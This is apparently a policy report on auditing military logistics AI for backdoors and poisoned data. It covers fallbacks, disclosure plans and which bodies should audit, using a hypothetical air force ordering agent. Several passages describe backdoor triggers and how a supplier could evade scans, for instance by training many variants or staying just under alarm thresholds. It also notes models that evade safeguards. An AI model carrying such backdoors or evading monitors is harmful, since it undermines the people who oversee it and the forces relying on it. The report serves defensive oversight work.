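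The air force therefore needs a way to carry on if the model fails. It could save the approved stock levels offline each month and practise switching to them in unannounced drills. Switching quickly would limit the pump shortage. Suppose a war doubles demand to one pump a month at each base, and a trigger makes the model lower each base's stock level from eight to six. The model would then skip the next two orders at every base. If staff restored the old levels after a month, each base would have missed about one order and could place it at most a month late. If they took six months, each base would be two pumps short and would have to wait eight months for replacements.

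A limit on sudden changes would help even before anyone noticed a problem. The model could raise the stock level for a critical part without approval, but a person would have to approve any reduction. Few critical parts should need less stock at the start of a war, so this would add little work. An attacker might respond by ordering enough useless parts to fill the warehouses and transport aircraft, so the air force would also need a cap on total orders.

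The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (*S. 4656*, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, would make some of these precautions compulsory for "high-consequence" military AI. Such a system would need realistic tests, fallback procedures, logs and continuous monitoring before it entered operations. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", but logistics is not among the categories that the Secretary of Defense would have to designate. A supply system would be covered only if the Secretary decided that its failure risked something like "major mission failure", so it could easily fall outside the rules.

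### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, an October 2026 bill sponsored by Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican senator, would cover contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours and submit 90-day certificates. According to Vincent, they would also have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

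Companies would certify information that includes any sabotage of their data or models and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

As of December 8, the bill was still a proposal. Its best chance of becoming law is probably as part of the annual defence act. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the version of that act that the Armed Services Committee approved in June, has a section on insider threat reporting by "large artificial intelligence contractors". In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described the reporting duty as part of the defence act. The motion to begin debate on the Senate version was withdrawn on July 23, according to BillTrack50 (2026). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a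 negotiated text that draws on its own version and the one the House passed in July. The reporting duty could become law this way only if that text includes it and both houses pass the text.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Ronny Jackson of Texas, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats but wouldn't oblige any contractor to follow it. A House Armed Services Committee proposal would set up a programme inside the Pentagon to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents. It would also protect some disclosures, though Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, finds the other details vague. That protection could matter a good deal, because a subcontractor's engineer may know about poisoned training data long before the company admits it.

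The $100 million threshold would leave out many suppliers of logistics AI. Whether a large agreement qualifies could depend on how officials measure its value. C3 AI's agreement for the Air Force's maintenance system would qualify if they counted its ceiling, but not if they counted only its first order.

### Reports from vendors

Critics can fairly object that a vendor's report is not an audit, because the vendor decides what to look for, judges whether a problem is material and writes the account of it. A vendor is unlikely to report a backdoor it planted and can't report one it hasn't found. If a dishonest employee has compromised the model, they might even help prepare the certificate.

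The deadlines depend on the contractor's judgement as well. The seven days start when the contractor discovers that an issue is material, so it could investigate for three months, decide that the issue is material and still report on time. With monthly updates, three new versions could arrive between one 90-day certificate and the next.

Even a prompt report leaves time for damage. The official allowed the ordering agent to commit up to $200,000 a day without a human buyer, so it could spend $600,000 in 72 hours or $1.4 million in seven days. This limit protects the air force during that time, whatever the vendor does.

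Mandatory reports would still be valuable, because the developer may be the only one who knows that someone copied its model's weights or altered its training data. A signed certificate also gives the government something to enforce, as the MORSECORP settlement showed. Without a duty to report, a company that finds a weakness in its own model has a commercial reason to fix it in the next update without telling the buyers who used the old version.

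Other proposals focus more on independence. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, would have Congress's auditor report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they examine. The Banks-Gillibrand bill could complement such a rule, with vendors reporting what they know and auditors checking it.

For example, if the contractor reported that someone had tampered with the fine-tuning data from March, the auditor could use the log to find every order that the affected version wrote, and the air force could cancel those not yet shipped. The auditor should also investigate if the air force's tests found a serious fault in the agent and the contractor's next certificate didn't mention it. Either the contractor's own checks were poor or it chose not to report the fault.

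Such checks require access that vendors may not want to give. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to tell a government customer everything relevant. It recommends contract clauses that oblige them to share information, and checks after deployment on the remaining risks. The air force should therefore secure the auditor's access to weights, logs and update records before it signs the contract. If a supplier later withholds them, the official can suspend the agent's power to send orders until the auditor has them.

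## What can be disclosed, and to whom

An auditor with the weights, logs and update records will learn things the contractor wants to keep from competitors and the air force wants to keep from enemies. Other people still need some of that information. A base supply officer has to know when to distrust a stock level, and a legislator who votes to pay for more of these systems has to know whether anyone tested them.

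Transparency here means showing a stated fact to a stated audience, because the word means little unless both are specified. The auditor should see that the stock model has set the hydraulic pump's level at six. If the manufacturer saw the same number, it could work out when a base was running short and raise its price.

Similarly, the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), tells teams to identify each group that deals with an AI system and work out how much the group needs to understand. Where security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full visibility, teams should find another way to give the group enough understanding.

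### Five audiences

Military users need to know what each product is approved for, what a fault might look like and how to switch to the saved stock levels. A list of backdoor scans would not help a supply officer decide whether to trust today's order for pumps. Under JSP 936, teams must tell operators the conditions a system was designed for, and should make people aware that it contains AI.

The auditor needs everything that could change the verdict, including anything that embarrasses the contractor. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 15 interviews, found that firms checking AI for British defence and security bodies often have limited access to training data and to details of how the buyer will use a system. Classification restricts access further. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is classified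 at least as highly as the data, and sometimes higher, because many records together can reveal more than any one of them. If the air force's repair records were secret, only auditors with security clearance could test the stock model.

Allied forces may draw parts from the same warehouse, or run software built on the same base model. They need to know the approved uses, any weakness that could affect shared stock, and the base model's hash, so that they can check whether their own systems use the same model. Telling them only that the agent "passed" is less useful, because countries may define a pass differently. British officials who adopt another country's AI must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard when the MOD issued the directive, and a shared standard would make such statements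 easier to interpret.

To decide how much to spend and whether the law is adequate, a legislature needs totals and trends: how many systems are in use, how many went into service with unfinished tests, and how often officials overruled an auditor. Under JSP 936, senior leaders keep evidence of their risk decisions to reassure ministers "and thereby" Parliament. This assurance is weak because it reaches Parliament through the people whose decisions are in question. A committee should also receive some evidence directly from the auditor.

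The public needs to know the rules, who applied them and what they decided, because it pays for the systems and includes engineers who might notice a flaw and small firms that might bid for contracts. JSP 936 says that defence must be "seen to be ethical" and calls for as much openness as security allows. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) gives an idea of how much openness that means in practice. It describes annual statements on responsible AI from the ministry's component organisations, 17 of which have a senior officer for the subject, and admits a shortage of skilled staff. But it names no system and gives no test results, so although readers learn that systems are being checked, they cannot tell whether any have failed.

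### The CETaS system card

A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. A *system card* covers the whole product, including the software around the model. In January 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a system card for national security bodies. Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald, of its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), drew on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their card has six parts:

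| Part | Main contents | What it could hold for the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, version, suppliers, main concerns, next review | A warning that the base model's training data are unknown |
| Mission and legal compliance | Permitted and prohibited uses, legal basis, alternatives that don't use AI | The rule that the agent may not plan war reserves |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work; origins of data, models, hardware and computing power | The subcontractor's fine-tuning records |
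| Performance and security | Test results, reasons for choosing each test, remaining security risks | Planted backdoors found and missed in trials |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | Whether the agent treats small suppliers fairly |
| Continuing requirements | Staff training, monitoring, dates of updates and reviews | The rules for monthly updates |

The supplier and the buyer fill in the card together. The template has a separate column for evidence, because suppliers tend to use existing cards to advertise. One official told the researchers that people can "just write down an opinion" on a model card.

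CETaS would let suppliers choose from an approved list of tests, so that the evidence suits how the system will be used. This makes sense for a quality such as fairness, which has no single measure. For backdoors, it would be better to test every bidder on the same planted examples, because a buyer can't compare detection rates measured on different attacks.

The people who fill in the card should not be the ones who assess it. Several interviewees wanted technical, legal and ethical specialists to share the assessment, and one suggested a board that advises a senior officer. Reviewers would also visit suppliers, speak to their security-cleared staff and obtain independent test results. They would review the card again after an update or a reported error. To support this, contracts would allow spot checks and require suppliers to save a dated copy of any system that causes harm and to disclose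 other customers who might be a security concern.

CETaS leaves open whether a supplier's refusal to reveal its training data should count against it. It acknowledges that methods for checking AI security need much more research, so the card is weakest on security, the subject that matters most for built-in compromises. In *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) warn that assessment can turn into a "rubber-stamping exercise" that gives false confidence.

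British agencies use parts of this approach. According to Karner and colleagues, national security bodies use model cards, standard sets of questions and ethics panels. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released Bailo, its software for storing model cards and putting each through technical and policy reviews. Bailo predates the CETaS proposal, so its use is not evidence that the proposal had an effect.

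The armed forces are further behind, and interviewees described their AI assurance as "nascent". The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners now covers system cards as well as model cards. Whittaker says in *AI and Defence* that the system card is meant to be a "single source of truth" about system-level risks. But the MOD says only that its organisations "can" use model cards when they buy AI, and it reports a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. So a supplier can probably still win a contract without completing a card.

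### The arguments for secrecy

The case for keeping audits secret has three premises: attackers can use published test methods to avoid detection, vendors lose trade secrets, and known weaknesses invite attack. Each is at least partly true but justifies less secrecy than officials and vendors may want.

An attacker who has the test can practise against it. Suppose a scan detects 90% of backdoors. A dishonest subcontractor with a copy could train 20 versions of the ordering agent, each with a different backdoor, and deliver one that passed. If the results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one version passed. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule from 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A backdoor scan has no equivalent of a key, so publishing it in full would help attackers evade it.

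But a secret scan can have faults that nobody outside the programme can find. Haselhorst and colleagues needed Microsoft's published method to find a backdoor that its scanner might miss. A buyer with a secret version of the same scanner might have trusted it for years. The air force could publish how its scans work and their measured error rates, but keep secret the test orders, the exact settings and which scans it will run on each delivery. The subcontractor could still practise against the published methods, but it would know less about the tests it would face.

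Vendors also have reasons for secrecy. Officials told the Alan Turing Institute that suppliers worry about trade secrets and copyright. A small subcontractor's training examples may be most of what it has to sell. This is a good reason to keep them from competitors, but not from an auditor bound by contract to protect them. An audit's outcome is not a trade secret. If nobody outside the programme learns it, a vendor that fails one armed force's audit can sell the same product to another.

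Buyers can compare vendors without publishing everything. In the Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026 according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, suppliers test their models against one another on defence tasks, and the ministry can compare the results even if they aren't published.

Secret requirements give established vendors an advantage. Karner and colleagues report that British police forces can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies. Something similar may be happening with AI testing in the United States. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models by its deadline of August 1, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. Large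 companies had read the rules but open-source developers were mostly left out, so Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports criticisms made by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The framework covers advanced AI in general rather than military purchases. Parts of it, such as test questions about cyberattacks, may need to stay secret, but a list of the companies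 that have read it would not help anyone build a backdoor.

The MOD has shown that a military standard can be mostly public. It published the main part of JSP 936 after replacing references to internal policies with a standard phrase. However, the ethical risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams that develop military AI. Readers who want it must ask their partner in the MOD, so a firm without one can't easily prepare.

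Disclosing a weakness is most dangerous before it is fixed. If the air force announced that the word "landmine" in a parts catalogue stops its agent from ordering, someone would try it. Software researchers often give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That may be too short for a backdoor in model weights, which is harder to remove. The air force can protect itself sooner by revoking the agent's permission to send orders.

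Keeping a weakness secret can do harm too. If an auditor finds a backdoor in a popular open-weight model and officials classify the discovery, every other user will keep running the model, including allies and perhaps the country's own army. Officials may also classify a failure because it embarrasses them. A weakness should therefore stay secret for a fixed period, which officials could extend only with the agreement of someone outside the programme.

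### Which details are dangerous

A useful test is to ask what an enemy could do with a detail that they could not do without it.

| Detail | What an enemy could do with it | Publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test orders | Train the agent to handle them perfectly | No |
| Alarm thresholds and scan settings | Shift forecasts by slightly less than the amount that raises an alarm | No |
| Open vulnerabilities | Use them | Not until the air force has closed them or switched off the affected function |
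| The written standard | Learn which broad kinds of attack the auditor looks for | Yes |
| Who audited the system | Try to break into the auditor's computers | Yes, but not the names of individual staff |
| Pass or fail | Guess which systems are weak | Yes, on fixed dates |
| Conditions imposed | Stay just inside the limits | Yes, without the figures |

The air force could publish every outcome, pass or fail, twice a year, after it has acted on the failures. Publishing only the passes would be a mistake, because an enemy could infer that any system not listed had failed. If the air force has only two or three AI systems, it might need to combine several years' results so that nobody can tell which one failed.

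The conditions also need some editing before they are published. The public can know that a human buyer must approve large orders, which explains how the air force has limited the risk. But a dishonest supplier who knew the exact limit of $5,000 could charge $4,999 to avoid approval. The public can also know that some parts keep their old stock levels, but an enemy could learn from a list of the 40 parts which shortages could ground aircraft.

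### Showing something without showing everything

A *classified annex* is a secret supplement to an open report. The open part of an audit might state that the agent passed with conditions, while a committee with the right clearances would read the scan results and remaining weaknesses in the annex. Few legislators have the time or technical staff to study the annex, and the open summary might make the agent look safer than the evidence supports. To reduce that risk, the auditor should write the summary and state in it how many serious findings are in the annex.

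A published hash can show that nobody has rewritten a sealed report. On the day the audit ends, the auditor adds a long random number to the report, computes the hash and publishes it. If a committee opens the report three years later, its staff can compute the hash again and compare. Without the random number, anyone could hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched a sealed verdict. The auditor can also publish a hash of the secret test orders before a vendor delivers its product, to show later that nobody rewrote the test to favour or harm that vendor.

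A hash can't show that the report was true. A dishonest official could also seal a favourable report and a critical one on the same audit, publish both hashes and later release whichever one suited them. A numbered register with one sealed report per audit would prevent this.

An auditor gets more evidence by inspecting the model inside a secure facility. The contractor brings the weights to a room with no outside connection, the auditor runs the scans, and only a report leaves. The contractor may ask the auditor to remove trade secrets from the report but can't change the verdict. The Alan Turing Institute suggests a similar arrangement, in which suppliers give auditors access to intellectual property through a trusted third party.

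Britain has tried this with telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products and source code. An oversight board led by a British cyber security official published yearly summaries. In 2019 the board told the public that poor engineering at Huawei had significantly increased the risk to British operators, while the operators received details of several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. The public could judge how serious the problem was without getting instructions for an attack. But inspectors struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in the equipment.

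Model weights are easier to match because the air force can compare the hashes of the inspected and delivered files. This doesn't work if the developer of a hosted model refuses to let the weights leave its building. The auditor then has to run the tests on the developer's machines, which could run a different model or record the secret test orders.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually allow checks without an inspection room. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each answer, which lets the air force confirm that the committed weights produced it. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo described a system that could produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If each of the agent's 400 small orders a day needed one 15-minute proof, they would take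 100 hours of computing. Checking a random 20 orders would take five hours, which is practical, but larger models would need much more computing time. The proof would show only that the approved model wrote the order, not that the model was free of backdoors.

### A disclosure plan for the stock model and the ordering agent

The air force should decide who will learn what before an audit finds anything, since officials will be under pressure to say little afterwards. Its plan could look like this:

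| Audience | What it sees routinely | What it learns if the auditor finds a backdoor | What the air force keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply officers and buyers | Approved uses, order limits, signs of a fault, how to switch to the saved stock levels | Within an hour: which functions to stop using and which parts to check by hand | Scan settings and test orders |
| Auditor | Weights, logs, training records, updates and contracts for both products | Immediately: the contractor's explanation and every order the affected version wrote | Nothing that could change the verdict |
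| Allies who share the warehouse | Base model's hash, approved uses, conditions that affect shared parts | Within a day, over a secure channel: the trigger and the hash of the affected model | The contractor's scripts and the air force's own list of critical parts |
| Legislature | Open report for all members; for a cleared committee, an annex with error rates, overruled findings and the largest plausible loss | Within a week, to the committee: the damage, how long it lasted and which checks missed it | Weights and test orders |
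| Public | The standard, the auditor's name, outcomes twice a year, the kinds of condition imposed and the sealed report's hash | Once the air force has closed the weakness, or when the secrecy period ends: what went wrong and what changed | Order limits, the list of critical parts and any weakness still open |

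## Which bodies should set and enforce the rules

The disclosure plan works only if somebody can make the air force follow it. If the auditor reports to the general who bought the stock model, the general can withhold the finding about the hydraulic pump, ask for a shorter version, or give next year's audit to someone more agreeable. The general need not be corrupt to do this, and may sincerely think the auditor doesn't understand pumps.

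### Seven jobs

Regulating military AI involves at least seven jobs, though arguments about who should do it often treat them as one. Someone writes the standard that the ordering agent has to meet, and someone accredits the people who check that it does. Testers examine the delivered files, and an official accepts the remaining risk. If the agent later sends a strange order, investigators find out why, and other officials decide whether to withhold money or ban the contractor. An overseer monitors everyone else and reports to the legislature on whether the arrangement works.

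Some of these jobs should be done by separate bodies. Whoever accepts the risk should not control the testers, because an official who wants the agent in use soon has a reason to end testing early. Nor should the people who approved a system investigate it, since they would be looking for their own mistakes. But the body that writes the standard can reasonably accredit assessors too, because it knows what they need to understand.

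A country with only two military AI systems can't staff seven organisations. It might manage with three: a technical body that writes the standard, accredits and tests; an air force that accepts the risk and enforces the contract; and a national audit office that investigates and oversees.

### Independence from whom

An auditor is independent of an organisation if that organisation can't choose the auditor, set its fee, dismiss its staff, refuse it access or change its report. Few auditors are independent of every organisation. For military AI, the main concern is independence from the vendor, the programme office that buys and runs the system, and the defence ministry above it.

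| Auditor | Independent of the vendor? | Independent of the programme office? | Independent of the ministry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm the vendor hires | No, since the vendor chooses and pays it | Yes | Yes, unless the ministry is also a client |
| The programme office's own testers | Yes | No | No |
| An air force audit office outside the programme | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it also reports to Congress |
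| The Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Independence usually means independence from the vendor, which protects the buyer if the vendor hides a fault. Independence from the programme office addresses a more common and less malicious problem, which is that people who have spent years on a project don't want to hear that it has failed.

An auditor's independence from the ministry seldom matters, but when it does, there is no substitute for it. If someone has secretly arranged for the agent to favour certain units, an auditor who answers to anyone involved is no help, whether that person is the head of logistics or the minister.

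Auditors outside the ministry are independent, but they find it harder to get clearances and repair records, and they know less about what a normal month at a base looks like.

### The United States

No single American body has the job of checking delivered military AI for built-in compromises, though at least eight have a piece of it.

The Pentagon's chief information officer writes its cybersecurity rules, including those for authorising systems and assessing suppliers. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team that must write an assessment framework for AI models by June 2027. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the team's other members, who include chief information officers, the AI chiefs of the combatant commands and the executives who run purchasing for each service. These people know the systems, and a framework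 written without them might be ignored. But several lead offices whose success depends on getting AI into use.

They also work for a Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to lean towards speed over contractors' security too. But they see one useful check in the law, which requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone in the team's work. The workload is likely to grow, because the 2026 act also promotes commercial AI in military logistics, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

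The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to an independent tester inside the department. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports directly to the Secretary and sends Congress an annual report. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

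A Secretary halved the main independent test office with a memo. Some of the office's work may well have been duplicated, but the cut suggests that other testers' jobs may also be insecure. Congress responded in part through section 1507 of the 2026 act. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Secretary must now certify specified matters to Congress before eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational testing. The test office also concentrates on major programmes, so it would probably never examine a stock model that costs a few million dollars.

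The National Security Agency (NSA) has some of the government's best people for this work. It sets binding security rules for "national security systems", and section 6601 of the 2026 act requires it to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. But the legal definition of a national security system excludes routine business applications, explicitly including those for logistics. NSA's binding rules might not apply to the stock model unless it held classified data or the department treated it as more than routine.

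A June 2026 executive order also directs NSA to join the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in running a clearinghouse where companies can volunteer to help find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). This could help with the software around a model, where most known attacks have happened.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belong to the Department of Commerce, so a defence secretary can't cut their staff. NIST writes methods, and it evaluated the detectors in the TrojAI programme. CAISI tests models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with American developers and can't block Pentagon purchases. The June order also provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's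 *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Testers could run many scans in a month, but the review covers the base model and would end long before a subcontractor fine-tuned that model.

GAO works for Congress and can publish what it finds. However, it normally reviews how programmes are run rather than scanning model weights, and the department can leave its recommendations unimplemented for years. The Pentagon's inspector general investigates wrongdoing from inside the department. By law, the Secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others across the government in January 2025.

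### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

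In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and has no deadline for finishing.

This could help the air force more than it might seem to, because the auditor of a base model's publisher may get to see training data that no buyer ever will. The companies behind all three models on GenAI.mil have signed the accord. The administration went from the accord to a hiring deadline in about three months, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon almost 18 months to write an assessment framework.

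The auditor's instructions are the weak point. As reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, but a planted backdoor does what its designer intended. The auditor would instead have to check whether the model does anything its users haven't agreed to.

The companies also choose and pay their auditors, and none of the four layers requires auditors to be accredited or to show customers the report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not name any members.

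For now, a government task force deals with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. If a company has a contract dispute with the Pentagon, the official it negotiates with could also help review its safety commitments.

Buyers can act before any of this improves. The air force could require bidders to obtain the external auditor's report on their base model, or a signed statement that the developer refused to release it. If several armed forces asked for the same thing, a developer that wanted military customers would have a commercial reason to agree.

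### The defence act for fiscal year 2027

The annual defence act is the most likely route to binding rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on December 8, 2026, when it still needed to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The print of the same date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had no bill number yet.

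Four of its sections deal with testing or the security of AI data. Section 217 concerns the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that looks after test ranges. A May draft of the section, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the centre to list, within 180 days, every American facility that could test weapons or "innovative technologies", including those of universities and private companies. The centre could also open regional hubs at home or abroad, which contractors could use. A laboratory able to scan models for backdoors could appear on the list, but the draft required only a description and a booking contact, not a check that the laboratory's scans worked.

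Section 218 changes the rules for an alternative testing pathway. Congress created such a pathway for new warfighting capabilities in the previous year's act, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Section 212 covers the deputy directors of the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports.

Section 234 sets up a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools search an organisation's storage for sensitive data and show who can access it. One might usefully show the invented air force that forty people at the contractor can edit the repair records, but it would not show how those records affected the stock model.

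Judging by their headings, none of these sections assigns anyone to look for hidden functions in delivered models. The May draft's title on cyberspace contained other AI provisions, any of which the negotiators may have changed or dropped. One would require the chief digital and AI officer to create a framework for "rapid onboarding" of models, so the official who has to assess models would also have to get them into service quickly. Another would update the policy on testing and auditability for AI that influences the use of force, which a spare-parts model would do only indirectly.

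The proposed incident-reporting programme comes closer to filling a gap, since no one is now clearly responsible for investigating cases where a model misbehaves but nobody is hurt. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give such investigators more information, though Vincent notes that it combines reporting duties with guidance that contractors could ignore.

The May draft also extended a demonstration of near real-time monitoring on weapons and required the Secretary to consider feeding the results into logistics and maintenance systems. That would give auditors evidence from the aircraft themselves. If sensors show pumps wearing out at the usual rate while the stock model forecasts a third fewer replacements, the mismatch should be investigated.

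### Britain, NATO, the European Union and India

In Britain, the MOD writes the rules, buys the systems and accepts the risk. The officers named under JSP 936 work for the organisations whose AI they approve. Project teams arrange most of the testing, with help from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The civilian AI Security Institute has more experience of attacking advanced models, as its poisoning experiments show, but it has no veto over what the MOD buys.

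Britain has a good precedent for separating these jobs. After the Nimrod disaster, Charles Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military flying, and the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It writes the safety rules, approves companies and audits units. It is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, whose head answers to the Defence Secretary and not to the commanders it regulates. This protects it from pressure from a programme office, though not from the Defence Secretary. Because it regulates safety, it would be unlikely to investigate the hydraulic pump shortage unless that led to an accident.

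| Job | Main holders in the United States | Main holders in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Pentagon information and AI offices, NIST, and NSA for national security systems | MOD, with security advice from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Accrediting assessors | The Cyber AB for supplier security; NIST's laboratory programme | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service |
| Testing | Programme offices and service test agencies, which the operational test office oversees on major programmes | Project teams and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
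| Accepting risk | Authorising officials | Named officers, and more senior people for riskier systems |
| Investigating | Inspector general and criminal investigators | Defence Safety Authority for accidents; police for crimes |
| Imposing penalties | Contracting officers, debarment officials and the Justice Department | MOD contract staff, ministers and prosecutors |
| Overseeing | Congress and GAO | Parliament and the National Audit Office |

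The accreditation row looks healthier than it is, because accreditors in both countries still lack a standard to judge a backdoor scan against.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board advises the alliance on responsible use and gives members a place to compare methods. It began work on its certification standard in February 2023 and missed its year-end deadline. The board can't refuse a delivery or fine a contractor. Each member buys its own supply software, so a NATO certificate would matter only if national officials chose to rely on it.

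The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Member states wanted this exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. But a base model that its developer also offers to civilians is not exclusively military, so the act's rules for general-purpose models still apply to it. The developer must publish a summary of the model's training data, even if it gives the weights away. For the air force's ordering agent, this summary could replace one "unknown" in the lineage with a rough description of the training data.

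The European Defence Agency, which helps governments cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The agency's members decide whether to act on it.

India's chief of defence staff launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. It tells the armed forces to judge AI on reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Many ethical codes do not list security explicitly. However, the Defence Research and Development Organisation, which helped develop the framework, is part of the defence ministry and designs much of the country's military technology. If it built the stock model, the vendor, the buyer and the people who chose the criteria would all answer to the same minister, so an auditor applying the framework would have to be independent of the ministry to be independent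 of the vendor.

### Four ways to organise the audits

Suppose a defence ministry runs 60 AI systems in its supply chain, most of them updated monthly, and has to decide who will audit them.

The buyer could set and enforce the rules itself. An air force audit office that sits outside the programme and reports to the deputy chief would have advantages over any outsider. Its staff already hold clearances and have the repair records. They can run a realistic wartime exercise and cut off the agent's power to send orders within the hour. They also know that two pumps on the shelf at a base in February is normal, which a consultant would need a week to find out. However, few of them will be experts in backdoors, and their promotions will depend on good reports from within the service they audit.

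A separate government body could serve every buyer. If the 60 systems rest on six base models, it would scan each base model once rather than ten times, and it would notice if an odd preference in the navy's agent also appeared in the army's. It could build up a private bank of planted backdoors and pay enough to keep specialists. The problem is its capacity to audit every version in full. If each full audit takes ten weeks of one tester's time, 30 testers working 45 weeks a year can complete 135 audits. Sixty systems with monthly updates produce 720 versions a year, so more than four in five versions would get a lighter check or none.

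Accredited private firms can grow faster than a government office and can hire people who would never work for one. The United States already uses private laboratories to test products for Common Criteria certificates, with NIST's programme accrediting the laboratories and NSA overseeing the scheme. Good experimental evidence supports the usual objection that a firm will be lenient with whoever pays it.

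The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own. In a randomised trial published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would work less well on AI, because a hidden trigger is much harder to detect than chimney smoke is to measure. Still, these measures cost little, and the White House accord includes none of them.

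Private firms have more difficulty getting access to classified information. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and a small testing company may not survive that long without work. Military AI auditing could also face the kind of assessor shortage that helped to halt CMMC.

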